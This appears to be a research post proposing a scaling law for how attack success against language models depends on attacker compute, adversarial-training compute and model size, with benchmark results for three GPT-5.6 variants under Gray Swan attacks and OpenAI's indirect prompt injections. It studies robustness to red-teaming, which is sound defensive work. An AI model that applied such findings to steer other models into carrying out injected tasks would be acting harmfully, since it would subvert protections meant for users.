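For some properties of language models, researchers have scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from a model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A scaling law for robustness would also have to include the attacker. One simple form it might take is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = c + α log A − β log D − γ log N

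Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds, A is the computing power the attacker uses, D is the computing power used for training against attacks, and N is the model's size. The other letters are constants that researchers would have to estimate from experiments. If γ is positive, larger models are harder to steer even with the same amount of training against attacks. If α is greater than β, the attacker gains when both sides increase their computing power by the same factor.

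Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. If attacker and defender both spent ten times as much, the odds of a successful attack would rise by a factor of 10⁰·², or about 1.6, so a 1% success rate would become roughly 1.6%.

To estimate these constants, researchers would need a series of models that differ only in size, and other series that differ only in training against attacks. Attackers would have to start over on each model with a known budget, and every model would have to remain equally useful. The formula would then have to predict the results for a larger model before anyone tested that model.

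Howe and colleagues have come closest to this, but only for classifiers, and their early experiments showed no clean formula linking model size to attack success. System cards can't supply the missing evidence because they don't give the models' sizes or the amount of computing used to train against attacks, and each new model differs from the last in many ways at once.

The three versions of GPT-5.6 are closer to a suitable series for this comparison because OpenAI released them as one generation. Sol is the most capable, followed by Terra and Luna. Anthropic reports their results on Gray Swan's benchmark, and TechRepublic reports their results against OpenAI's own indirect attacks.

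| Model | Gray Swan: success within 15 attempts | OpenAI: average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The most capable model was the hardest to steer with Gray Swan's attacks but the easiest, by a small margin, with OpenAI's. Perhaps all three models learned to resist attacks like GPT-Red's about equally well, and the more capable ones were better at extending that resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Howe and colleagues saw something similar in their larger classifiers. Alternatively, Luna may sometimes have been unable to carry out OpenAI's injected tasks, as small models were in 2023. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving each model the injected tasks as ordinary user requests and counting only the attacks whose tasks it could complete.
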